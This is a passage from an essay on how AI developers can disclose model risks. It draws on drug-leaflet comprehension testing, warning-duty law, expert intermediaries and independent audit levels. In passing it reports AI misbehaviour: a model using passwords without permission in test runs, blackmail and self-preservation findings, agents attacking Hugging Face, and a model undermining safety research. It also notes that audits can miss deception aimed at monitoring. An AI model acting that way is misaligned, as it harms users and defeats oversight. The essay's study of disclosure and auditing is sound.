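AI models differ from drugs most seriously in harms that are rare and shared. Researchers could count akathisia because it affected about a quarter of the people who took Abilify in the trials. Nobody can run a trial to count catastrophes, and a row reading "Catastrophes: 0 of 800 runs" would be worse than no row. The drug facts box partly solves this problem by describing Abilify's uncommon but life-threatening side effects in words, outside the table. A developer could do the same for biological weapons, using the wording it would use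 for any danger it can't rule out. But a hospital that refuses a model can still be attacked by other people using it, whereas a patient who refuses a drug avoids its side effects. The network row therefore gives the hospital a reason to strengthen its defences but almost no help in deciding what to buy.

### Whether a fixed format still helps

One could reply that a fixed format matters most when readers can't judge the evidence for themselves. An expert can find the password result on page 212 and work out what is missing. A ward manager who can't do that can still learn one table and look for the same row each time. She will notice if the row is blank or missing, even if she knows nothing about how to test a model.

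This is a good argument for keeping the same questions but a weaker one for keeping the same tests, because a manager who can't judge the evidence also can't tell when a row has stopped being informative. For example, once every new model solved the whole hacking test, the row would read "100 of 100" year after year while the models became more dangerous. A better rule would keep the question about breaking into networks, let testers replace the simulation when it becomes too easy, and require them to mark the change so that nobody compares results from different tests.

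The argument also depends on who chooses the rows. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook on which trials and outcomes to include, tried it with seven FDA reviewers, and hoped that the agency's reviewers would eventually write the boxes. A developer that writes its own box could leave out the password row and add three more about rosters. The result would look like a drug facts box, and readers who trust the format because they can't check the contents would be the easiest to mislead. Developers should therefore not choose the core rows, although they could add others underneath.

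## Testing whether readers understand

A developer can fill in a well-designed risk box and still not know whether a ward manager understands it. Drug companies have the same problem with the leaflets in their packets. European law requires them to consult likely users of a new medicine and revise the leaflet accordingly. American drug regulators and the organizations that standardize safety signs also test comprehension, though they set the pass mark differently.

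### Leaflets and labels

The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one way to test a leaflet and lets companies propose others. HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's medicines agency, still refer companies to that guideline. In the test it describes, the company writes 12 to 15 questions on the important and difficult points and tries them on three to six people. An interviewer then sees ten new people one at a time, for at most 45 minutes each. They can consult the leaflet, but the interviewer asks the questions in a different order from the text and asks them to answer in their own words. The company rewrites whatever confused them and repeats the test on new people until a group of ten does well. It then tests the same version on ten more.

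The Commission wants companies to include people who find written information difficult and to leave out doctors, nurses and pharmacists. For each question, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must show they understand it. Since 90% of 90% is 81%, the Commission asks for 16 correct answers out of 20. It doesn't allow averaging, so perfect scores on how to store the tablets can't make up for 12 out of 20 on what to do after an overdose.

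British guidance, the *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers*, has the same rule against averaging. One of its sample questions asks what a patient would do if she noticed unusual aches in her legs after starting the tablets. A reader can't answer it just by pointing to a sentence about side effects.

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends a stricter statistical test for the labels of drugs sold without a prescription. Before testing, the company chooses the most important messages and sets a target for the share of people who should understand each one, based on how serious a mistake would be. The label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above that target. The company should also test enough people with low literacy to report their results separately.

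The FDA prefers questions that make people use the drug label, such as how many teaspoons to give an 8-year-old boy who weighs 52 pounds. It warns against relying on questions with two possible answers, such as whether it is "okay or not okay" for a pregnant woman to take the drug. If 60% of readers understood the label and the rest guessed, an average of 80% would answer such a question correctly, so interviewers should also ask people to explain their answers.

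### Safety symbols

*Graphical symbols* (2014), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), tells testers to show people a symbol, say where it might appear, and ask what it means. If the symbol calls for action, testers also ask what the person should do. ISO lets the organization considering the symbol set the pass mark.

The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for American safety symbols, gives a pass mark from a draft of the American standard. At least 85% of answers must be correct, and no more than 5% may be "critical confusions", broadly misreadings that could put someone in danger. The protocol's example of a poor answer is "gears and hand". A good answer explains that moving gears could injure you and tells you to keep your hand away from the machine. According to In Compliance Magazine's *ANSI Z535.3*, the 2022 revision of the American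 standard dropped multiple-choice testing as outdated.

A limit on dangerous misreadings is useful because some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. Someone who mistakes a hot-surface warning for an electrical one will probably still keep her hands off the surface, while someone who thinks it marks a place to warm her hands will touch it.

Symbols already in use often fail these tests. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* reports that 13 of 22 signs met a 67% pass mark used by ISO, but only five met the American mark of 85%. The sign for toxic material scored 22.5%. According to the 1991 protocol, symbols for radiation, biohazards and lasers were very unlikely to reach 85% among the general public, because these hazards are unfamiliar and hard to draw. Many AI hazards are also unfamiliar, and although a developer can explain them in sentences instead of symbols,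 it should expect to need several attempts.

### Checking one patient at a time

*Teach-back* tests whether a single listener understands. After explaining an operation, the doctor asks the patient to describe it in her own words, corrects any mistakes, and asks again. In *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension* (2024), law professor Valerie Gutmann Koch proposes that doctors be legally required both to disclose the risks, benefits and alternatives and to make sure patients understand them. Koch thinks doctors would use techniques like teach-back more often if the law made them responsible for comprehension.

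A court could apply this proposal by asking either whether the patient understood or whether the doctor made sure she did. Koch prefers the first question because the second is easier to confuse with the existing duty to disclose. A question about effort fits AI developers better, since they owe people a fair opportunity to understand and can't interview everyone exposed to their models. They could still borrow from teach-back in places. For example, when an IT manager connects a model to a folder, the software could ask her one question about the risk and explain the answer if she gets it wrong.

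Testing a notice on a sample of readers shows whether similar customers can understand it with reasonable effort, though not whether any particular customer has understood it. That is most of what a fair opportunity requires. The Commission tells interviewers to reassure participants that the interview is testing the document, not them.

### A test for one warning

Suppose a developer wants to test a shorter version of the invented letter to the hospital:

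> In 28 of 800 test runs, this model used passwords without permission. We had switched our safeguards off, and we have not measured how often this happens with them on. We recommend keeping the model away from places where staff store passwords.

The notice is for whoever decides which hospital systems the model can use, so the developer should recruit hospital managers and IT staff. It should exclude anyone who has worked on testing AI, for the same reason the Commission excludes pharmacists. Patients can't follow the notice's advice, so they need a different notice and a separate test. In *User/readability testing* (2017), Hungary's medicines agency, OGYÉI, asks companies to consider the circumstances in which people will use safety materials. A manager will probably read this notice between other emails, so the developer should send it to participants among other emails.

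It then chooses the facts that readers must grasp and writes a question for each:

| Fact | Question | Correct answer | Dangerous misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may use passwords nobody gave it | "You let the model sort a shared inbox. Colleagues sometimes email each other their logins. What could go wrong?" | It could use the logins | "Nothing, because nobody told it to log in" |
| Nobody has measured the problem with safeguards on | "A colleague says the safeguards are on, so the problem is solved. What do you tell her?" | We don't know that | "She's right" |
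| Keep it away from stored passwords | "The model needs a folder that holds old rosters, a phone list and a spreadsheet of logins to patient records. What do you do first?" | Move the spreadsheet, or refuse access | "Connect it" |

"In how many runs did the model misuse passwords?" would be a poor question, because a reader could copy "28" from the notice without knowing what to do about it. Not every wrong answer is dangerous. A manager who thinks the model misuses passwords in 28% of runs has misread the notice, but her mistake will make her too careful.

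The developer should set its pass mark before it sees any results. The experts who agreed on what biobank donors must understand began to relent once they learned how many people had failed. Suppose the mark is 80% and the developer applies it, as the FDA would, to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. The FDA doesn't say how to calculate the interval, but the Wilson method works well for percentages. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of readers, the lower end is:

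[*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

| Correct answers | Share correct | Lower end of interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58.4% | Fail |
| 86 of 100 | 86% | 77.9% | Fail |
| 88 of 100 | 88% | 80.2% | Pass |
| 172 of 200 | 86% | 80.5% | Pass |

A score of 86% fails with 100 readers but passes with 200, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance. With only 20 readers, only a perfect score would pass. Meeting the European rule of 16 out of 20 is therefore weak evidence that most patients understand a leaflet, although requiring that score on every question makes it harder for a leaflet to pass by chance.

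For dangerous misreadings, the developer could require the upper end of the interval to be below 5%. This would allow no dangerous answers to a question with 100 readers and at most three with 200, since four would put the upper end at 5.03%.

Even in a test with 200 readers, a decent notice can fail. If 86% of all hospital managers would answer a question correctly, the notice would pass on that question only about 55% of the time. At 90%, it would pass about 97% of the time. The developer should improve the notice until it is well above the pass mark before paying for a large test.

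Small groups are good enough for finding confusing sentences. If a sentence confuses one reader in four, the chance that it confuses none of ten readers is 0.75^10, or about 6%. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) describes a similar approach, in which researchers tested a summary on 40 members of the public in four rounds of ten. The summary explained why European regulators had approved a medicine.

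Suppose three of the first ten managers say that the safeguards solve the problem. The developer could change the second sentence to "We do not know whether our safeguards prevent this" and try the notice on ten new people. Once these small rounds reveal no more faults, the developer can run the full test on 200 people who have never seen the notice. A developer that sends out the notice unchanged after it fails is in the same position as Dr Singh, who kept using an explanation after learning that patients misunderstood it.

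### What a pass can hide

An average score can hide poor understanding among weaker readers. If 172 of 200 people tested on a notice for the general public answer correctly, they could include 152 of 160 confident readers (95%) but only 20 of 40 people who read with difficulty (50%). Such gaps are common in medicine. Koch cites a review in which less educated patients understood less in 10 of the 19 studies that examined education. A separate pass mark for weaker readers would reveal the gap, though with only 40 of them, 37 would have to answer correctly to pass. Language differences are harder to deal with. The Commission normally accepts a test in one language and relies on the company to check the translations, so a Hungarian patient may get a leaflet that nobody has tested in Hungarian. A developer with users worldwide can test its notice in the main languages, but probably not in every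 language its users read.

A developer that knows the questions can also write a notice that answers them and little else. The Commission forbids trivial questions, but it recommends that the leaflet's writer help to draw up the questionnaire, because writers learn from seeing where readers get lost. This is sensible in the early rounds, but for the final test someone else should write fresh questions about the same facts and keep them from the notice's writer. Readers might still miss a fact that is in the notice but not in the test. The FDA accepts this for minor messages, so it matters a great deal who decides which messages are minor.

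Readers can also understand a warning without realizing that it applies to them. A manager might answer every question about an imaginary hospital correctly and forget that her own staff keep logins in a shared spreadsheet. The FDA says that comprehension studies don't predict behavior, and it has separate guidance, *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), on testing whether people can tell if a drug is suitable for them. The developer could ask managers which of their own systems they would keep the model away from, then check a month later what they had connected. Some would still have connected the wrong folder because they were busy or their boss insisted. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the developer had failed to inform them.

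Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer to a test question. A regulator has settled what a leaflet should say before patients are tested on it, but specialists can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model would help a novice make a virus. If the developer marks "probably not" as correct, it is testing whether readers agree with the developer. Koch suggests that patients who understand more may also agree with their doctors more often. Even if that is true, agreement is a bad measure of understanding, because patients can agree with their doctors without understanding them.

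Developers can avoid much of this by asking readers what the tests found and what they left open. An expert who is sure the safeguards work can still correctly answer that nobody has measured whether they do. Developers could give the questions to specialists with opposing views and rewrite any that one side gets "wrong". Developers would still have to decide which facts to include in the notice, and the specialists may disagree about that too.

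A developer that marks its own test has reasons to be generous. The Commission lets drug companies run their own tests, but they must give the regulator the questions, the answers, the interviewer's notes and every version of the leaflet they tried. Developers could publish the same things and have an outside firm score the answers, though they would still have a conflict of interest because they would choose and pay the firm. They should also announce each full test beforehand. A notice that only 80% of readers understand has about a 2% chance of passing on any one question, but if a developer tested twenty trivially different versions, the chance that at least one would pass is about 30%. A medicines agency can refuse to approve a badly tested leaflet, while a developer that tests a notice voluntarily can ignore the result unless a large customer insists on a pass.

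## Relying on expert readers to inform everyone else

A developer could object that it never meant the public to read its system card, so testing whether the public understands it is pointless. Few patients read the trials behind a new drug, but they can ask a doctor who knows the results. Similarly, a developer could write for experts and leave them to tell everyone else what matters. If one expert spends ten hours on a 300-page card and writes a summary that 100,000 people each read in two minutes, she saves them nearly a million hours compared with reading the card themselves. She will probably also understand it better than most of them would have. This arrangement should also appeal to anyone who worries about the accumulation of notices.

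Disclosure informs people only if experts read the card and pass on what they learn. Courts have faced the same problem with dangerous products and have worked out when a company can meet its duty to warn by warning an expert.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

The **learned intermediary doctrine** requires manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices to warn the doctor but not the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) explains that doctors are better placed than patients to understand a treatment's risks and benefits. Once adequately warned, the doctor takes on the duty to inform the patient. A patient whose doctor says nothing can sue the doctor but not the manufacturer.

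Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression. She says she was warned only about short-term memory loss and that the treatment left her with permanent brain damage. Somatics, which made the device, argued that a stronger warning would have changed nothing because her doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, holding that Himes could show the missing warning mattered if her doctor would have passed it on and a prudent person in her position would then have refused treatment. So a warning given to the doctor is partly meant to inform the patient's own decision.

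Somatics' lawyer also claimed that the doctor had never read anything the company sent him. The judges did not decide whether this would defeat the patient's claim, because it was outside the question before them. That question matters a great deal for AI, because a developer that posts a system card on its website often doesn't know whether a particular expert has opened it.

A doctor can warn a patient on a drug manufacturer's behalf because he knows her, has a legal duty to tell her what is material, and controls whether she gets the drug. Nobody between a frontier AI developer and the public does all three. A ward manager, for example, can sign up for a chatbot without consulting anyone qualified to judge it.

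### Warning a manufacturer about asbestos

Between 1969 and 1979 William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled asbestos cement pipe that left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In 2011 he learned he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres. He sued Special Electric, which had brokered sales of asbestos to the pipe's manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Special Electric argued that it had no duty to warn a customer as knowledgeable as Johns-Manville.

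The **sophisticated intermediary doctrine** became part of California law with the Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016). It lets a supplier discharge its duty to warn the people who eventually encounter its product, on two conditions:

1. The supplier gives the buyer an adequate warning, or knows that the buyer is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger.
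2. The supplier actually relies on the buyer to warn those people, and has good reason to.

The supplier has to prove both. Whether its reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could effectively warn people itself.

Special Electric couldn't establish either condition. Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products, had known about the hazards since the 1930s, but there was no evidence that it knew how dangerous crocidolite was. Special Electric supplied this especially toxic kind of asbestos, and one of its salespeople had told customers that it was safer than other kinds. Special Electric also offered no evidence that it had counted on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not even warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

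In an earlier Californian case, by contrast, the court decided that a maker of ski bindings had done enough by warning a rental shop. The maker knew that its bindings were incompatible with certain untreated plastic boots, and it taught the shop how to recognise and treat those boots. It had no effective way to warn individual skiers, and the shop had its own legal duty towards them.

### The same test for a system card

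*Webb* concerned a raw material. Morrison Foerster's *California Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine* (2016), a law firm's note on the case, suggests that the doctrine could also cover many component suppliers. Whatever courts decide about AI models, the doctrine's conditions are a sensible guide to the moral duty to inform people. Suppose a developer discloses in its system card that its model misuses passwords, and expects a hospital's IT department to tell staff on the wards.

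The IT department knows that software can be insecure, much as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but the department may not know that this model will use passwords nobody gave it. The developer therefore has to warn the department, and a sentence on page 212 may not be enough. If the developer's sales team has also called the model its safest yet, the developer's position is close to that of the crocidolite salesman's employer.

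The developer could show that it relied on the hospital by producing a contract in which the hospital agreed to brief its staff, or emails asking how the hospital planned to do so. If a developer just posts the card and assumes that somebody will explain it, it has no such evidence, because it hasn't relied on anyone in particular.

The developer has to do more when the risk is more serious. For an extremely dangerous product, the Supreme Court of California suggests that a supplier may need to ask about the intermediary's warning practices. The court also considers how knowledgeable and careful the intermediary is, whether it has a legal duty to warn people, and whether it has a reason not to. A hospital has duties to its patients, but a company that sells rostering software built on the model may be less dependable because a warning could reduce its sales.

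An AI developer can also warn people directly far more easily than a company that ships asbestos by the bag. It can put a notice on the screen of everyone who uses its chatbot, so it has little excuse for relying on others to tell those users about the risk. Its excuse is much better for the hospital's patients, because it doesn't know their names.

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed that Special Electric should lose, but she thought the first condition was too lenient. If a supplier may assume that a knowledgeable buyer knows about the danger, the buyer may assume the same about the next company, and everyone down the chain can stay silent. The same could happen with a system card if the developer assumes that researchers will read it, the researchers assume that journalists will report their findings, and the journalists assume that hospitals follow the news.

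### Who does the reading

Most people who interpret AI documents for the public aren't part of any supply chain. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, runs its own tests on models and has compared the contents of developers' safety frameworks. A hospital can learn from the *International AI Safety Report* that tests before release often miss problems, but it would have to look elsewhere to learn whether a particular model handles passwords safely.

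Other groups score the developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades companies' safety practices more generally in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only what companies commit to in those frameworks.

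| Scored by | Companies | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 | Compare companies' reports and public information with a list of facts they could disclose, and give a score out of 100 | Average 41; IBM 95; xAI and Midjourney 14 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Seven experts grade evidence on 37 indicators | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; Meta D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |
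| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | Score each framework on 65 weighted criteria | Anthropic 34%; OpenAI 33%; median 18%; Cohere 8% |

Experts who score companies' disclosures can bring out new facts as well as interpret old ones. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly added companies, but some companies also disclosed less. In 2025, for instance, AI21 Labs no longer disclosed how much computing power it used for training, as it had in 2024.

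The scores are most useful for comparing companies, though the scorers don't always agree. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both could be right, since Stelling and colleagues give credit only for explicit commitments and ignore research and model cards. But a nurse who learns that Anthropic got a C+ still doesn't know whether its model invents drug doses.

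Commentators often get closer to what a buyer needs because they can explain what a disclosed figure means. A hospital manager who read that Claude Opus 4 resisted 89% of attacks using hidden instructions might have thought the model had done well. Willison, who knows about security, called the result "still really bad" and added that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

### How the information gets lost

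Doctors who keep a risk from their patients can be taken to court, but Willison has no duty to read a system card or to mention the parts that matter to hospitals. Regular indexes are more dependable but slower. Wan and colleagues took a year to produce their latest edition. The newest Future of Life Institute grades use evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, which was too early to cover Astra. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced the following February.

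Vivid findings also get more attention than duller ones. In his post on Claude Opus 4, Willison quotes long passages on blackmail and self-preservation, and describes the "spiritual bliss" that copies of the model express when they talk to each other. He quotes one sentence on biological weapons, which says the model's results were mixed. He was writing about what interested him, and much of the post is about ordinary security. But someone who relied on it would learn far more about how the model talks to itself than about biological weapons, the danger most likely to reach people who never use it.

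News editors also choose what to emphasize. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) leads with the finding that companies had weakened their safety commitments, including promises to pause development. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated story, leads with the industry's failure to deal with existential threats. Both choices are defensible for a news outlet, but neither story would help the hospital's IT manager.

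Intermediaries also make mistakes. The NDTV story correctly places DeepSeek just behind xAI, which came seventh, but later swaps the ranks of DeepSeek (eighth in the original table) and Z.ai (fifth). The Future of Life Institute makes a subtler mistake in its own summary, writing that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety when the best grade in its table is a D+. The sentence is literally true, but a journalist who repeated it would make the leading companies sound better than they are.

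Readers also depend on developers for access, and sometimes for work. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index prepared their own reports for it, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that did so and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher. They need that cooperation again for the next edition, which is a reason to stay on good terms. One of them, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. Stelling and her colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third in their ranking. Both teams disclosed these ties, and neither tie shows that a score was wrong. But a patient trusts her doctor partly because he doesn't work for the drug company, and people who rely on AI experts would want similar independence. (Whether any of these experts can verify what developers tell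 them is a separate problem.)

Even an independent expert who reads everything may reach few people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter, thezvi, argued in October 2026 that OpenAI's system card for Astra was alarming "for those with ears to hear". But people without his background need someone like him to interpret the card, and most of them have probably never heard of his newsletter. Eli Tyre, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that the vast majority of Americans don't even know about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Tyre cites no survey, but if he is right, a finding that appears only in a system card has little chance of reaching them.

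David Robinson, the lead writer of the Astra card, resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that he explained why in an Atlantic essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, but his essay is about safety culture rather than disclosure. He thinks the company moves too fast from one launch to the next and that AI developers should draw on safety expertise from other fields. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues there had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it is working more with outside evaluators and pauses training when it needs to slow down.

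Mowshowitz suggests that writing the Astra card may help explain why Robinson thought the culture was broken. This is only a guess, because Robinson gives other reasons in the passages Mowshowitz quotes. The resignation shows a limit of expert reading, which is that experts can pass on only what the developer has written down or what an insider tells them. Nobody could have learned about the staff's backgrounds from a list of test results.

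### Language models as readers

A hospital manager can also give the system card to a language model and ask whether the product will misuse her passwords. This avoids several problems with human experts. The model can read the card on the day it comes out, answer her question rather than pick the most striking finding, and match the word "credential" in the card to her question about passwords. It could also answer in Hungarian.

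Some evidence on how reliable this would be comes from 2025, when Wan and colleagues tried using AI agents to find information about companies' practices. The agents helped meaningfully but couldn't replace human researchers, so the team reviewed by hand every item the agents retrieved. Models have improved since then. The study also tested search, so it doesn't show how often a language model would make mistakes in summarizing a system card.

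Small error rates add up over a long document. Suppose a language model reports each material fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If the card contains ten material facts, the model has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of getting them all right. The manager can't tell which summaries are wrong without reading the card, which she was trying to avoid.

A developer could measure the error rate before recommending this method to customers. It could give the card to several language models, ask them the questions from its comprehension test, and have outside specialists mark the answers. Questions about missing evidence deserve the most attention, because "nobody has measured password misuse with the safeguards on" could become "no misuse found with safeguards on" in a careless summary. The developer should also test rivals' models, since customers might reasonably hesitate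 to ask a company's own model about its dangers.

Language models are much less useful to people who don't know they have anything to ask. A patient would have to learn that her hospital uses the model, find the card, and think of a question about passwords. The hospital is much better placed to do this for her.

In *Webb*, Cantil-Sakauye pointed out that advances in information technology may help suppliers identify and warn the people at risk. A frontier developer can now use its own models to draft separate notices for hospitals, schools and bakeries, and pay specialists to check them. As this gets cheaper, it becomes less reasonable for the developer to rely on readers of the system card to warn everyone else.

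## Making risk claims checkable by outsiders

Suppose a developer tells a hospital manager that its model misused passwords in 28 of 800 test runs. The manager understands the claim but has only the developer's word for it. The developer may have run the whole test three times and reported the best result. In 2020 Miles Brundage and others proposed that AI developers make *verifiable claims*, which outsiders can check. Whether developers owe people verifiable claims or only true ones depends on why they have a duty to inform anyone.

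### Taking the developer's word

The duty arises because the developer knows more about the risk than others do. Before the letter, the manager didn't know how often the model misuses passwords. Now she knows what the developer says about it, but only the developer knows whether that is true. Because she still knows less than the developer, part of the reason for the duty remains.

An honest developer could object that it told the truth, so the manager's doubts are her own problem. But a dishonest rival would send her the same letter, and she would be reasonable to discount both. If the honest developer could easily give her a reason to believe it and doesn't, it hasn't done much to help her choose. (This goes further than the Royal Society's demand that data be assessable.)

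People accept much expert testimony without checking it. When a patient takes her doctor's word about a drug, it would be odd to say that he hasn't informed her because she can't repeat the clinical trial. So the duty to inform people about AI risk can't require that everyone be able to check every claim.

But the patient's trust partly depends on other people's checks. A regulator has reviewed the trial, another doctor can give a second opinion, and a doctor who lies can lose his licence. The owner of a heater can believe the tag on its cord partly because a consumer magazine could buy the same heater and test it by leaving it running. A frontier developer profits from its model and keeps much of the evidence to itself, so its word alone is weaker evidence. An independent party should be able to check the developer's important claims and tell the people who rely on them what it finds. The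 manager can check some claims herself, such as whether the model draws up good rosters.

### Secrets and trusted checkers

Complete openness can also hurt people. If a developer published transcripts of a model explaining how to make a virus, anyone could check the finding but also follow the instructions. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that malicious actors could use some of its safety information and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The danger of misuse is the better reason for secrecy, because publication would harm the people the duty is meant to protect, whereas commercial secrecy mainly protects the developer. The two reasons are hard to separate in practice. A source cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can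 overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

A middle position is to let a few trusted people see the private evidence and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues propose this for frontier AI. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, so they can examine secrets without taking them away. The developer shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then prepare its models for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

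Under this arrangement the manager trusts the auditor instead of the developer. That helps her only if the auditor has less reason to mislead her and has seen enough to know whether the claim is true.

### What different checks can establish

The least demanding check is to read the evidence. If the developer publishes its transcripts and scoring rules, a specialist can count the 28 misuses and see whether the developer scored doubtful cases fairly, but she can't see runs that it left out.

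She could also rerun the test, although she probably wouldn't get exactly the same result. Counting 40 misuses in 800 runs wouldn't prove that the developer lied, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large from the developer's figure about one time in seven. A bigger problem is that the developer ran its test with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do, so she would be testing a different product.

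With deeper access to the model, an outside researcher could remove the safeguards and try tasks of her own. But to find out whether the developer ran the test three times, she would need to see the developer's internal records or talk to the staff who ran it.

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access | What auditors can establish | What they can miss |
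|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with the model, some private documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, records of decisions and interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable tests; breaches of policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
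| AAL-3, high | Several years, with every model, all relevant staff and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent, with checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

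An AAL-1 audit would therefore probably miss that the developer had reported the best of three tests, but an AAL-2 audit could catch it if the auditors happened to look at that test. A hospital that reads only that a model was "independently audited" can't tell which kind of audit it was.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These costs are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. Some contributors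 work for organizations that evaluate models, such as Apollo Research and METR, and so have an interest in more auditing. But Brundage and colleagues openly acknowledge that the lower levels, including the one that the best current evaluations reach, miss a lot.

Even with a perfect audit of a test, a hospital may not know what will happen on its wards. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about settings outside the test. An audit can also become misleading within days if the developer changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold.

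### Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods, some on large amounts of computing power, and some on settings that Anthropic doesn't offer the public.

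These obstacles don't mean the results are false, and some are easier to remove than others. A sponsor could pay for the computing, and Anthropic could publish its settings. If it published a private test, other developers could train their models on the answers, so it would be better for a trusted evaluator to rerun that test.

Rerunning a test also requires the model to be available. When Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users to comply with a US export-control directive, so for the time being customers couldn't repeat even an ordinary test.

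Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than they did about how its models compare with competitors' and about *contamination*, which happens when a model has trained on material from the tests. However, Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contamination. It had also added a background security measure that, without telling the user, makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks. An outsider who reran a benchmark and got a lower score than Anthropic did might not know whether Anthropic had exaggerated or the security measure had lowered the score.

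Simula drew its most serious criticism from Anthropic's own card for Mythos 5. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. It also handled self-harm risks less well and was less protected against hidden instructions. Anthropic reported all this, but under a reassuring headline. Simula found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Careful readers can notice when a summary is more favorable than the evidence, as long as the developer publishes that evidence.

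### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what trusted checkers can add. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Someone with only the public report would have had great difficulty discovering this.

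But METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal". METR is easier to trust than Anthropic on this question because it doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It could still be wrong, though, and it acknowledges that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks.

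Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't rule out showing them to a second team. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to receive unredacted reports at AAL-3, and several independently chosen teams to do the checking at AAL-4. The public would still have to trust somebody, but others would be more likely to notice one team's mistake.

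### Evaluators inside the companies

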